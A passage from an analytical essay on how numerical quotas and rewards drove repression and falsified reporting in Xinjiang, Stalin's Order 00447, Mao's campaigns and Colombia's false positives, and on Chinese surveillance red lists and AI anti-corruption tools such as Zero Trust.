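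An official in Tuwet, a township in the same county, denied that there was a 40 per cent quota but acknowledged a target. According to the figures he gave in Radio Free Asia's *One in 10 Uyghur Residents of Xinjiang Township Jailed or Detained*, 1,721 of the township's 32,000 people were in camps and 1,731 were in prison, about 11 per cent in total. In Aqsaray, nearly 15 per cent of people were in camps at the end of 2017. Either 40 per cent was a goal nobody seriously expected these townships to reach, or it was the share of people they were supposed to investigate.

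The most recent witness is Zhang Yabo, a Han Chinese man who worked in Hotan's detention centres and police from 2014 to 2023 and then fled the country. In *Xinjiang’s Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended* (2026), a Foreign Policy article, he describes quotas in 2017 and early 2023. He says local officials filled the 2023 quotas by searching through ten years of residents' lives for minor disobedience. Missing a weekly flag-raising ceremony or owning dumbbells could lead to up to 15 days' detention. Zhang is named and supplied documents that verify his service, but they don't prove that the quotas existed. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, which campaigns against the Chinese government, promotes his account in *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China’s Police Apparatus* (2026).

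These witnesses spoke years apart and to different people, so some places probably had numerical targets. But none of them produced a written order containing a number, and a single region-wide quota remains unproven.

The evidence that the Party punished leniency is much stronger. Wang Yongzhi ran Yarkand, a county of 900,000 people. At first he followed orders, building two large detention facilities and putting 20,000 people in them, but he then quietly released more than 7,000. The Party detained and prosecuted him, and had its investigators' report and his confession read aloud to officials across Xinjiang. He may have confessed under duress, but the internal report also lists his refusal to round people up as an offence, while the public announcements called him corrupt. Official statistics show that in 2017 the Party opened more than 12,000 investigations into members in Xinjiang over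 the "fight against separatism", more than 20 times as many as the year before.

Wang also had a target for reducing poverty, and he wrote that it would be impossible to meet with so many working-age people in the camps. He expected to lose his promotion as a result.

### Invented extremists and invented answers

The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said officers began by arresting people for spreading terrorist videos, funding a militant group or taking part in riots. Once officers had quotas to meet, they arrested people "randomly", including drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they considered lazy, and accused them of being extremists. If this is accurate, officials were inventing threats to satisfy a metric that rewarded high numbers.

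The same official also described inventing evidence that people were harmless. Officers had far too many verification tasks to do properly, so when the platform lost track of a villager, they would visit and ask a leading question, such as whether he had been working in the fields for the last few days. If he said yes, they wrote on the form that everything was fine. The app's location record would have shown that an officer had been there, but not whether the officer had asked a serious question.

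The witness was unsure whether officers did this out of conscience or fatigue. The practice may have protected people, since by this account the village committee and police had at first detained anyone officers marked as suspicious. It also filled the database with unchecked answers.

This is one anonymous person's account, but other sources support parts of it. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee complained of careless checks as early as June 2017, in Bulletin No. 14. Human Rights Watch reports that academics found frontline officers elsewhere in China careless about collecting data for the Police Cloud.

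Zhang describes a third kind of falsification, in which county officials routinely hid the true number of detainees from their superiors. He saw this in 2019 while working at the headquarters of Hotan County's camps. The officials had carried out sweeping detention orders and feared that the high numbers would make their county look "unstable". If he is right, officials who first had a reason to detain more people later had a reason to report fewer, and the regional leadership's own estimates may have been too low.

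### Broad rules and an intended policy

The Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet that Human Rights Watch analysed in 2020, shows what counted as a threat. It covers more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture, all apparently flagged by the IJOP. Researchers checked it partly by showing it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 of their close relatives. One woman, Ms T., was in a camp for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it.

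Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions on the list. They did not accuse any of these people of committing or planning violence, and about four in five had been detained because of something a relative had done. The reasons listed for other detentions include repeatedly switching off a phone, travelling to Shanghai, and being born after the 1980s and deemed untrustworthy.

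The number of suspects depends heavily on how these rules are written. Suppose 1,000 people in a county open new phone accounts one month, and each has five close relatives, with no relatives in common. A rule that flags the relatives adds 5,000 people to the list, though nobody has become more dangerous. The regional committee's *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists at least 4,122 people for repeatedly opening and closing accounts with the same identity card. Some may have been hiding something, but people also do this to get a cheaper phone contract.

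Many of these threats can fairly be called invented, but that doesn't mean the software malfunctioned or gamed its instructions. There is strong evidence that the leadership wanted mass detention all along. Indoctrination sites began opening within months of Xi Jinping's 2014 speeches on Xinjiang, about two years before police advertised for the IJOP. According to Ramzy and Buckley, the documents indicate that leaders settled on plans in early 2017 to detain Uyghurs in large numbers. A 2018 speech by the minister of public security, published by ChinaFile, points to Xi's informed support and to further spending on detention facilities.

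A leaked script from the city of Turpan is even stronger evidence that the detentions were not a mistake. Officials were to use it with students who came home from university to find their families gone. If a student asked whether the relatives had committed a crime, officials were to say that they had not, but that "unhealthy thoughts" had infected their thinking. So the software had not misled the government into believing that these detainees were criminals.

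The leaders' reaction to the June 2017 figures also fits this explanation. After the platform led to more than 16,000 detentions in one week, Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, wrote on the bulletin that the prefectures should intensify their checks. If the leaders had wanted the platform to find a few violent people, that many detentions should have worried them.

This explanation accounts for the scale of the detentions better than a faulty metric does, but less well for the drunkards, whom officers had to relabel as extremists, and for the numbers that counties hid. Xi had told officials in 2014 not to discriminate against Uyghurs and rejected calls to eradicate Islam, so he may not have wanted everything that local officials did in his name. Probably the leadership chose mass detention, the platform made it faster to find people to detain, and pressure on local officials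 made the selection even more arbitrary.

### The government's account

The Chinese government describes these measures as counter-terrorism. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it uses surveillance to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respects privacy and legal rights, and does not target any ethnic group. Police credit the IJOP with helping catch a petty thief and someone involved in unlawful financial transactions. After the New York Times published the leaked papers, Beijing said it would "never be soft" in Xinjiang, according to Modern Ghana's *China blasts Xinjiang documents leak* (2019).

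In 2014 Uighur militants with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in south-west China, and an attack on a market in Urumqi killed at least 39. Ramzy and Buckley judge that the crackdown appears to have suppressed violent unrest. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that the people the platform flagged were dangerous, for the same reason that a petitioner staying at home doesn't show that the Tianjin software was right.

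Human Rights Watch found that most of the behaviour the app treated as suspicious had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion, which partly supports the claim about ethnicity. But the Kuai Ya search counted only Uyghur users, and people lost points in the risk scoring for being Uyghur.

The government's own figures also make it hard to believe that officials were mainly detaining terrorists. In a March 2019 white paper, it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Officials in four prefectures sent more people than that to the camps, 15,683, in one week of June 2017.

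## Arrest quotas and body counts in the Soviet Union, Mao's China and Colombia

Soviet archives contain many written orders that set a number of people to detain, with separate figures for each region, whereas no such order from Xinjiang has surfaced. Mao Zedong put figures in his own telegrams, and Colombia's army had a secret list of rewards for killing guerrillas. The Soviet Union, Mao's China and Colombia are the clearest cases of repression by more-is-better metrics, and in all three, officials counted harmless people as enemies on a large scale. It is less clear how much of the killing the numbers caused, or whether they endangered the people who set them.

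### Order 00447

In the summer of 1937 Joseph Stalin expected a war and wanted to get rid of anyone who might help the enemy. On 2 July the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, told regional leaders to register criminals and former kulaks (peasants whom the state had dispossessed for being too prosperous) who had come home from exile. Each region had five days to report how many it wanted to shoot and how many to imprison. Nikita Khrushchev, then Moscow's Party leader, registered 41,305 people and put 8,500 of them down for execution, according to *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's biography of the secret police chief Nikolai Ezhov.

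Ezhov's police force, the NKVD, used these replies to write Operational Order No. 00447, dated 30 July 1937. It gave each region two "limits", one for a first category of people to be shot and one for a second category to be sent to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. The limits totalled 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison terms, and the NKVD had four months to carry them out. Gregory, in a chapter also titled *The Great Terror* in a different book, calculates that this required 883 executions and 2,240 prison sentences every working day. Ordinary courts could not have kept up. Instead, a panel of three, usually the regional NKVD chief, the Party secretary and the prosecutor, passed sentence from a short indictment.

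Gregory, an economist, compares the order to a Soviet production plan, except that factory managers rarely asked for a higher target, whereas the regions constantly asked for higher limits. An NKVD chief needed only names to deliver the extra enemies he promised, while a manager who promised more steel had to find the ore and coal to make it.

The order formally barred regional chiefs from exceeding their limits, but it also invited them to request higher ones, and Ezhov made it fairly clear that he would agree. In October he told the new NKVD chief in Smolensk that it was "better too far than not far enough". Western Siberia had a limit of 17,000 people, including 5,000 executions. By early October officials there had arrested more than 25,000 people and sentenced almost 14,000 of them to death.

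The requests continued into 1938. *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016), from the Bukovsky Archive of Soviet documents, reproduces a telegram in which the region's Party secretary reported using up his quota and asked for 3,000 more executions and 2,000 more camp sentences. The archive's *31 January 1938, Pb 5748* (2017) lists a request from Ukraine to raise its quota by 30,000 people. In May, Omsk asked to execute another 1,000 people, as many as its original limit.

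| | Shot | Sent to camps or prisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the order, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
| Older estimate of the final total | 387,000 | about 380,000 | 767,000 |
| Estimate published in 2021 | 443,220 | 388,672 | 831,892 |

The two estimates come from *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, a page on The Dmitriev Affair, a website named after a Russian historian of the terror. The newer estimate implies that the NKVD imprisoned twice as many people as the order had planned and shot nearly six times as many as planned. Gregory says 681,000 people were shot under the order, but that is probably the total for all the terror's operations, including separate campaigns against Poles, Germans and others.

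### Fear and ambition among the regional chiefs

Regional NKVD chiefs had reason to be afraid. Ezhov called them to Moscow on 16 July 1937. One of them, Sergei Mironov of Western Siberia, later testified that Ezhov threatened those who were slow to find enemies. The NKVD arrested at least four regional chiefs that month. The Omsk chief, who by one account had protested against the quotas, lost his post on 23 July and was under arrest by 10 August.

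Aleksandr Uspenskii of Orenburg, who was also at the meeting, said instead that the chiefs had tried to outdo each other with gigantic figures. He and Mironov both gave their accounts in 1939 as prisoners of the NKVD, so neither is a reliable witness, and Mironov had an obvious interest in saying he had acted under threat. Jansen and Petrov also found that two of the chiefs whom Ezhov supposedly criticised were promoted that autumn. Some chiefs were probably frightened and others ambitious, but either motive would have led them to ask for higher limits.

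The initiative also came from both the central government and the regions. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010) examines the regions' part in choosing the target groups, setting the first limits and extending the deadline. The central government had asked local police how many enemies were in their areas, and then judged the police by how many they caught.

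### How arrests produced more suspects

The order required investigators to uncover all of a prisoner's "criminal connections". According to Gregory, investigators routinely tortured prisoners, who could always supply more names. When Mironov told Ezhov that the evidence against some alleged conspirators in his region was unconvincing, Ezhov told him to imprison them first and sort it out afterwards.

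The number of arrests can grow quickly this way. Suppose the police arrest 1,000 people, each of whom names five others, and the police arrest two of those five. If no name comes up twice, the second round brings in 2,000 people and the third 4,000, and after five rounds the police hold 31,000. If they arrest only one in ten of the people named, each round is half the size of the one before and the total never reaches 2,000. In both cases, the number of "conspirators" depends on how many names the interrogators extract and how many they follow up, whether or not there is a conspiracy.

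The Gorky telegram fits this pattern. The region had already sentenced 9,600 people, but its Party secretary reported that up to 9,000 anti-Soviet elements were still on its register.

Paul Gregory's book *Terror by Quota* (2009) describes Stalin as adjusting the scale of repression to the threat he perceived, and accepting that innocent people would die so that no enemy escaped. Ezhov reportedly told the regional chiefs that shooting an extra thousand people would be no "big deal", which supports the second point. But Stalin's idea of the threat came largely from the police and Party officials carrying out the repression. They warned him of growing rebel bases, and the confessions at the Moscow show trials encouraged stories of mass poisonings. If he raised the limits in response to such reports, the police would arrest more people, extract more confessions and report a bigger threat.

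### Quotas and the killing of the elite

The terror killed much of the Soviet elite. Of the 1,966 delegates to the Party congress of 1934, the police arrested 1,108 and executed 848, or 43 per cent. By comparison, they executed fewer than one in 200 of all Soviet citizens in 1937 and 1938. But the elite was so small that Gregory puts its losses at a fraction of 1 per cent of all the repressions in those two years.

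Quotas don't explain most of these deaths. The purge of the Party elite began after the murder of Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad Party leader, in December 1934, more than two years before Order 00447. A military court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders in June 1937, seven weeks before the order. Under the order, Stalin approved a number and local police chose the people, but for the elite he approved the names. An article from the Hoover Institution describes how he personally signed "shooting lists" of prominent Bolsheviks while the regions worked through their limits. In 1956 Khrushchev told the Party that Ezhov had sent Stalin 383 such lists, which included the names of Party, army and economic officials.

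The two systems did overlap. Ezhov also told the regional chiefs to prepare to arrest anti-Soviet groups inside the Party and the state apparatus, and Mironov then reported a conspiracy within Western Siberia's leadership. Robert Eikhe, the Party chief there, had warned in early 1937 that exiled kulaks in his province included "inveterate enemies". The police later arrested him too and shot him in 1940. Pressure to find enemies probably led to some of the accusations against officials, but it is hard to say how many.

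The policemen who ran the operation weren't safe either. Stalin needed a scapegoat for the excesses and dismissed Ezhov in November 1938, and Ezhov was shot in February 1940. Chiefs who found too few enemies had lost their posts in 1937, but finding plenty didn't protect Mironov and Uspenskii, who were both under arrest by the spring of 1939.

This is weak evidence that a quota system can endanger the leader who runs it, because it never threatened Stalin. He set the limits, controlled the lists and stopped the operation when he chose. The system destroyed many of the people who operated it, but mostly because he decided that it should. His control over the names also protected the people he wanted to keep. If local police had been free to fill their limits with ministers and marshals, the quotas might have been more dangerous to the leadership, but the Soviet case provides no evidence either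 way.

### Mao's one per thousand

In October 1950, a year after taking power, the Chinese Communist Party ordered a campaign to suppress counter-revolutionaries. Local officials were slow to respond. Many were busy reviving the economy, and they knew from earlier campaigns that the Party might later blame them for excessive violence. Mao began to suggest numbers, telling Shanghai that it would probably have to execute one or two thousand people that year to solve the problem.

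In February 1951, Hubei province reported that it had executed about 8,000 people. It planned another 7,000 executions in the first half of the year and 10,000 more by the end of 1952, which would bring the total to 25,000, or one per thousand inhabitants. A Politburo meeting that month adopted the same ratio for the whole country and decided to carry out half the executions first. In April, Mao capped executions at one per thousand in the countryside and set a lower cap for cities. Beijing, with two million people, had executed 700 and planned to execute 700 more, and Mao thought that should be enough.

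No known document explains the ratio. In an article from the mid-1920s, Mao had estimated that big landlords and their families, whom he regarded as the source of all counter-revolution, made up one in a thousand of China's rural population. He gave no source for the estimate, and the match may be a coincidence. But in 1953 North Vietnam's Communist Party, which had Chinese advisers, adopted the same ratio for executing landlords. It is very unlikely that officials had counted the dangerous people in both countries and found the same share.

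Officials filled the quota partly by widening the definition of a counter-revolutionary. They executed people for their actions under the previous government and treated some ordinary criminals as political ones. Many prefectures let county committees impose death sentences, which made trials faster and less careful. Hubei later checked 382 executions in 88 townships and found that 63 of them, about one in six, were for crimes that had not deserved death.

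By the spring of 1951, Mao was worried about losing control and tried to use the quota to limit the killing. The central authorities told eastern Sichuan to return the power to impose death sentences to higher officials by 15 April. Local Party organisations there executed 6,000 people in the six days up to the deadline. In May the minister of public security reviewed 30 provinces and found that eight had killed at least one in every thousand people and six had killed at least two. According to the historian Frank Dikötter, cited in Yu's *Mao Zedong set official quota for killing, says historian Frank Dikotter*, Mao tolerated up to three.

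After a pause in the summer, the central leadership allowed 100,000 more executions by the end of 1952. Some officials complained that this was too few. By early 1953 they had carried out at least 220,000.

The 8964 Museum cites official figures from 1954 that give a total of 712,000 executions, or about 1.3 per thousand of China's population. The true number may be much higher. Zhou's *Violence during the Great Leap* reports from archival research that killings in Guizhou and Sichuan, in the south-west, far exceeded the quota. The historian Yang Kuisong writes that in April 1951 Mao criticised some places for killing too many people and concealing it. Local officials had a reason to find more enemies when Mao wanted more executions, and to report fewer deaths once he began to complain about excess. County officials in Xinjiang similarly hid how many people they had detained, according to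 Zhang Yabo.

### Rightists by percentage

In 1957 Mao turned on intellectuals who had criticised the Party. He told officials that roughly 10 per cent of the about five million intellectuals outside the Party were "rightists", which would be about 500,000 people. The campaign ended with about 550,000 people labelled as rightists, some of them Party members. They lost jobs and reputations, and many kept the label for two decades.

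Universities, offices and other work units received quotas of rightists, which cadres had to fill. *Everyday Life in Maoist China* (2020) explains that a cadre who found too few risked a black mark in his personal file for lack of political commitment, or even being labelled a rightist himself. At Shandong University, one group of 105 students had a quota of seven. Investigators collected material on ten of them, and eight were eventually labelled. A classmate in the Party told one student that he had been labelled in 1958 because the group was still short of its quota. Some units reportedly chose whoever had gone to the toilet during the meeting, and in others people volunteered.

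The Shandong case suggests that the final total matched Mao's estimate because units looked for rightists until they had enough. This is a simpler explanation than Mao having judged the intellectuals' mood well. An earlier purge, inside the Party and government from 1955, fits this pattern too. The leadership first expected to purge 5 per cent of the staff, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent, and the result was 1.23 per cent. This match doesn't prove that the target determined the result, because the leadership may have lowered the target when early investigations were finding few enemies. But when cadres reliably meet a quota, the number they report is poor evidence of how many enemies there were.

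### Colombia's false positives

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in August 2002, after promising to defeat the country's left-wing guerrillas. He expanded the army from about 160,000 soldiers to 430,000 by the end of the decade and pressed it to show results. In the six years after he took office, soldiers across the country murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives", a euphemism, since the soldiers generally knew that their victims were not guerrillas.

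In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal that Colombia created after its 2016 peace agreement with the largest guerrilla group, counted at least 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008. Many were poor, homeless or mentally ill, or were petty criminals. Soldiers abducted them or lured them to remote places, shot them and put weapons beside the bodies. Some of the staging was careless, and investigators found a man with his boots on the wrong feet and weapons that nobody had fired.

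According to *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020), a secret Colombian army directive of November 2005 set payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups. The money was supposed to go to civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some received it. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but any number for ordinary fighters. No superior had to approve an operation beforehand, and soldiers could use intelligence produced afterwards to justify a killing. Commanders also gave medals, promotions and leave. One soldier said a killing earned his unit 15 days off, and that soldiers tried to "earn" leave before important holidays.

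Some commanders set their own quotas. Colonel Borja, who confessed to 57 false positives, testified that his superior, Colonel Peña, wanted their brigade to have the most kills in the country and removed officers who didn't meet the target. After a general replaced Peña and began to investigate, the brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60. China's petition rankings made provinces compete in a similar way, but for the lowest number.

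The official figures also became implausible. Between 2002 and 2007 the government counted more than 50,000 guerrillas killed, captured or demobilised, although estimates put their total strength at about 15,000. New recruits could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

Prosecutors' offices in Colombia had to investigate combat deaths, so soldiers presumably needed a body to claim a kill. The investigations confirmed that someone had died but didn't reliably establish who it was. This prevented officers from inventing dead guerrillas on paper, which would have harmed nobody, but soldiers could still murder people and report them as guerrillas.

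Other countries have also rewarded deaths. Acemoglu and colleagues cite histories of the Vietnam War in which American soldiers describe counting dead civilians as enemy fighters because promotions and leave depended on the body count. A Philippine police officer told Amnesty International that his unit received between 8,000 and 15,000 pesos for each drug suspect it killed and nothing for an arrest.

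### A model of the officer's choice

Acemoglu and colleagues adapt Holmström and Milgrom's theory of an employee with several tasks. An officer can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into killing civilians and disguising them, and his superiors see only a combined measure of the two. How much a dead civilian adds to that measure depends on α, a number between 0 and 1. It is low where local courts investigate killings well and high where they don't. In the simplest version of the model, where one kind of effort doesn't make the other harder or easier, the effort he puts into killing civilians is

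b = k × r × α / c

Here r is the strength of the rewards, k is how much he cares about them, and c is how burdensome the effort is to him. Stronger rewards increase b, especially for ambitious officers in places with weak courts. If courts always discover the truth, α is zero and so is b, however strong the rewards.

Stronger rewards also increase honest fighting, which can kill civilians by accident. Under the model, if most false positives were such accidents, places with weak courts should also have seen a larger rise in the number of real guerrillas killed. If most were murders, those places should have seen a larger rise in civilian deaths, but not necessarily in guerrilla deaths.

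### What the Colombian data show

To test this, the researchers followed 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Their data on killings came from a Jesuit organisation that collects press reports and accounts from local clergy. They measured how weak the courts were by judicial officials' share of all complaints about public servants from 1995 to 1999. They measured ambition by the share of local brigades under colonels, who were hoping for the difficult promotion to general. They used old versions of the army's website to work out who had commanded each brigade.

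The table gives averages per municipality per year. "Fighters" are guerrillas and paramilitaries killed by government forces.

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive incidents | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Incidents in which fighters died | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Fighters killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

False-positive incidents became 13 times as common while the strong rewards were in force, but the number of real fighters killed fell. Accidents are therefore unlikely to explain most of the civilian deaths.

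The researchers then compared municipalities, adjusting for fixed differences between them, national trends and many local conditions. False positives rose more where courts were weak (coefficient 0.159, standard error 0.039) and where colonels commanded more of the brigades (coefficient 0.032, standard error 0.016). Deaths of real fighters did not rise more where courts were weak, which is what the murder explanation predicts.

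These effects are fairly small. In the paper's simulations, putting generals in charge of every brigade would have prevented 52 of the 750 incidents in the sample, or 7 per cent, and bringing every municipality's courts up to the best level would have prevented 76, or 10 per cent. Together, the two local differences account for about a sixth of the incidents. The researchers suggest that the rewards themselves may have mattered much more, but every municipality had them at the same time, so comparing municipalities can't measure their overall effect.

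Colonels and weak courts were not assigned at random, and Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal effects and that they can't rule out the influence of other changes over time. The result for courts holds up well when they change the method. The result for colonels is less secure, since it becomes smaller and statistically insignificant without the controls for local conditions. It also depends mostly on the later years, because there were hardly any colonel-led brigades in 2003 and 2004.

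After 2008 the share of colonel-led brigades kept rising, to 44 per cent on average, but false positives almost disappeared, which counts against the possibility that colonels were simply worse at controlling their men. The timing doesn't show that ending the rewards stopped the killings, however. In 2008 the press revealed that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá. The government then changed the reward rules, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors, so r and α in the model fell together.

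The data also leave out most of the victims. The sample contains 1,181 civilian deaths over 11 years, compared with the tribunal's 6,402 over seven. The study would underestimate the effect of weak courts if killings were more likely to go unreported where courts were weak, or overestimate it if local clergy reported more thoroughly in those places.

The study gives good evidence that soldiers killed civilians deliberately and moderate evidence that weak courts made this easier. The claim that the rewards caused the surge depends more on the surge's timing and soldiers' testimony than on the regressions, but the testimony is specific and comes from people who took part.

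The rewards don't seem to have made Colombians safer. Guerrilla and paramilitary attacks did not fall more where colonels commanded more brigades, and the army attacked these groups less often there. Complaints about judicial officials also became a larger share of all complaints in those places. The model predicts this, because an officer who benefits from false positives also benefits from weaker courts. But the evidence that officers damaged the courts is only suggestive, because in some versions of the analysis the colonels' areas already differed in 2002, before the rewards began.

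## How surveillance software treats officials

Some Chinese authorities have asked suppliers for surveillance software that would protect officials automatically, whereas Stalin decided personally whom to spare. The software uses a "red list" of people it must ignore. But the Party's discipline inspectors, who investigate officials, have been trying out software that watches officials closely. In 2019 a newspaper reported that several local governments had turned off one such system.

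### Red lists

The evidence for red lists comes from bidding documents quoted in the same Honolulu Star-Advertiser article that described Tianjin's petitioner software. One national procurement document described the red list function as being for "people who need privacy protection or VIP protection", and another, from Guangdong province, specified government officials. The reporters also found more than 100 documents describing surveillance of blacklisted "key persons", such as petitioners, drug users and people with mental illness. They gave no figure for red lists, so it's unclear how common these are.

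A camera system has to recognise an official before it can suppress a match, so it presumably needs his face or identity number on file. When he walks past, the software matches him to the red list and suppresses the result. It could delete the sighting, hide it from ordinary searches, or keep it searchable and cancel only the alarm. The published extracts don't specify which. The difference would matter to Beijing, because central investigators could unlock a hidden record but not recover a deleted one.

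The exemption could hide other people's connections as well as the official's own movements. Police often look for groups by checking who meets whom. In 2020, police in Nanning bought software that could search for more than three "key people" checking into the same or nearby hotels. Suppose an official takes bribes from ten contractors who never meet each other. A system that recorded everyone's meetings would link all ten to him, but if he were on the red list, they would appear unconnected. If a group of officers were planning a coup and all of them had VIP protection, the system would not show their meetings at all.

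There are also sensible reasons for a red list. A searchable record of where ministers spend their evenings would be valuable to foreign spies, blackmailers or a plotter inside the police. The exemption also protects ministers from being wrongly flagged as threats. It matters less to the central leadership if discipline inspectors have other information about the same people, since bank and property records are probably better evidence of bribery than street cameras are. No published case shows a corrupt official or a plotter escaping because of a red list. The risk depends a good deal on who can edit the list, since a county police chief who could add names might add his business partners. The extracts also leave out who has that access.

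### What Zero Trust checked

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's internal control bodies jointly developed a system that its researchers called "Zero Trust", according to Chen (2019) in the South China Morning Post article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The system had access to more than 150 protected central and local government databases, which it used to map officials' social relationships. It looked for events such as an unusual rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official, a relative or a friend. It then calculated the chance that the event involved corruption and alerted the authorities if that chance passed a set threshold.

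Some officials might fabricate data, but the system could compare different sources and flag discrepancies. If a county claimed to have built a village road, for instance, the system could check satellite images. This makes gaming harder. A county had to bribe only one clerk to hide a petition, but to hide a missing road from this system, it would have to falsify the accounts and somehow the satellite images too.

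The researchers credited Zero Trust with catching 8,721 officials since 2012 for embezzlement, abuse of power, misuse of government funds and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country, in relatively poor and isolated areas. One researcher said this was to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful ones.

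The total for Zero Trust seems high for an experiment. China disciplined more than 1.4 million people over roughly the same period. If 1 per cent of them worked in the trial areas, Zero Trust would have helped catch about 62 per cent of those 14,000 people. The total may therefore include every case in which inspectors consulted the system.

Chen doesn't report how many of the people the system flagged were innocent. A researcher told him that the system was right in most cases but not very good at explaining how it reached its conclusions, so a human had to work closely with it. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, Hunan province, said his agency treated the results as a reference and verified them, and that humans always made the final decision.

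A claim that an official took a bribe is easier to check than the Tianjin software's predictions of petitioners' trips, because the bribe has either been paid or it hasn't, and inspectors can look for the money. But they need to know where to look. If the software identifies a car registered to the official's brother-in-law, they can start there. If it gives only a name and a high probability, they may have to go through years of accounts and contracts, and they could still miss the evidence that the software's result was based on.

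### Why some local governments turned it off

By early 2019 Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan, had stopped using Zero Trust. One researcher suggested that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". The local authorities did not respond to questions. Zhang said that his agency was one of the few still using the system and was under enormous pressure, but he insisted that its main purpose was to "save" officials at an early stage of corruption. The system was also still running in Xiushui county, in Jiangxi province. A discipline official there said that nobody in government was willing to hand over the necessary data, but that they usually complied "with a bit of pressure".

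The article's headline raises the possibility that officials turned the system off because it was too efficient. If they did, the software was flagging embezzlers as its designers intended, not gaming its specification. Embezzlement breaks the Party's own rules, but the people it flagged, or their colleagues, rejected the system anyway and had the power to do so. Petitioners in Tianjin, who may dislike the police software at least as much, can't shut it down.

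The researchers who favour this explanation built the system, so they would naturally rather believe that it worked too well than badly. A fairly accurate system could also have become unpopular for good reasons, and even an honest county leader might have wanted to get rid of it. Suppose a county employs 10,000 people, of whom 500 are corrupt, and the software flags 60 per cent of the corrupt ones and 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 300 guilty people and 190 innocent ones. It would be right "in most cases", as the researcher put it, but inspectors would have to investigate 190 innocent colleagues without being able to tell them why.

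Some officials objected that no law or regulation authorised a computer to access sensitive databases, although Chinese authorities need no warrant to collect personal information about ordinary citizens. The objection was convenient for anyone with something to hide, but it may also have been sincere. In January 2026 the law professor Yang Weidong was still calling for clearer limits on such technology and strict compliance with the Personal Information Protection Law, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) in China Daily.

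The system may also have been too much trouble to run. Discipline officials spent many hours labelling data by hand to train it. In a Liaoning University policy brief, Wang Ximan and colleagues (2025) list problems with similar tools in their province, including incompatible data standards, unclear rules on who may use the data, and a shortage of staff who understand both discipline work and computing. A poor county in Hunan probably had the same problems in 2019.

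Zhang's remarks, made under his own name, are good evidence that the system met resistance, but they don't establish that resistance caused the shutdowns in the other three places. Nearly everything known about Zero Trust comes from this one article, and most of its sources are anonymous. Later retellings don't help establish what happened. Xiong writes in *The Sword That Cuts Inward* that several provinces reportedly suspended the system and that it could monitor 60 million officials, but the original article named three places in one province and described a trial in 30 counties and cities.

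Similar tools in China at the time are better documented. In 2016 inspectors in Hubei province compared data on eight benefit programmes, including rural welfare and payments for returning farmland to forest. They found that 317,406 people had received money they did not qualify for, in cases involving 59,209 Party members and officials, according to Liu and Liang (2016). China Daily's *Big data technology helps China's Guizhou fight corruption* (2018) describes how inspectors in one Guizhou county noticed that a government car had travelled between the same two towns for 23 days in a row. A town's Party chief had been using it privately, and he repaid 6,900 yuan for fuel. So a total of 8,721 officials is believable, even though the details of Zero Trust remain unconfirmed.

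### The tools inspectors use now

The central leadership continued to support using software to supervise officials after three local governments in Hunan dropped Zero Trust. The Party's top discipline commission endorsed big data in January 2025 and called for a digital supervision system a year later. In early 2026 eight government agencies issued guidelines on using AI to detect corruption in public tenders, according to Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. Since the Hunan governments dropped Zero Trust, a research team has also studied AI in the supervision of tenders in Hunan and elsewhere.

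The best-known case comes from Jiangshan, a small city in Zhejiang province. Years after 26 companies had bid to install lighting there, inspectors ran the old records through a new system. It flagged possible bid-rigging because the winner had unremarkable qualifications but scores far above average. Investigators then found that the winning company's owner had paid 500,000 yuan to influence the tender through Feng Jiang, an official who later managed financing for the city's state assets (Lü Qian, 2026, *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜*). A court sentenced Feng to two and a half years in prison in November 2025.

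An inspector could understand that warning at once, which was apparently not true of many of Zero Trust's warnings. Ma (2026), in *用AI查贪官*, explains that Zhejiang turned the methods used in more than 1,000 past cases into over 300 rules, and that such systems still mostly compare records against rules written by people. Readable rules have a drawback, though. Lü warns that once a model can identify one form of bid-rigging, the people doing it may switch to another.

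Local authorities publish a good deal about how many alerts their systems produce.

| System | Alerts | Leads passed to investigators | Leads per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang, grassroots officials, 2021 to August 2025 | 198,000 | 59,000 | 30 |
| Wuhan, housing repair funds, from August 2026 | 260 | 65 | 25 |
| Jingmen, Party inspections | over 3,900 | 85 | 2 |

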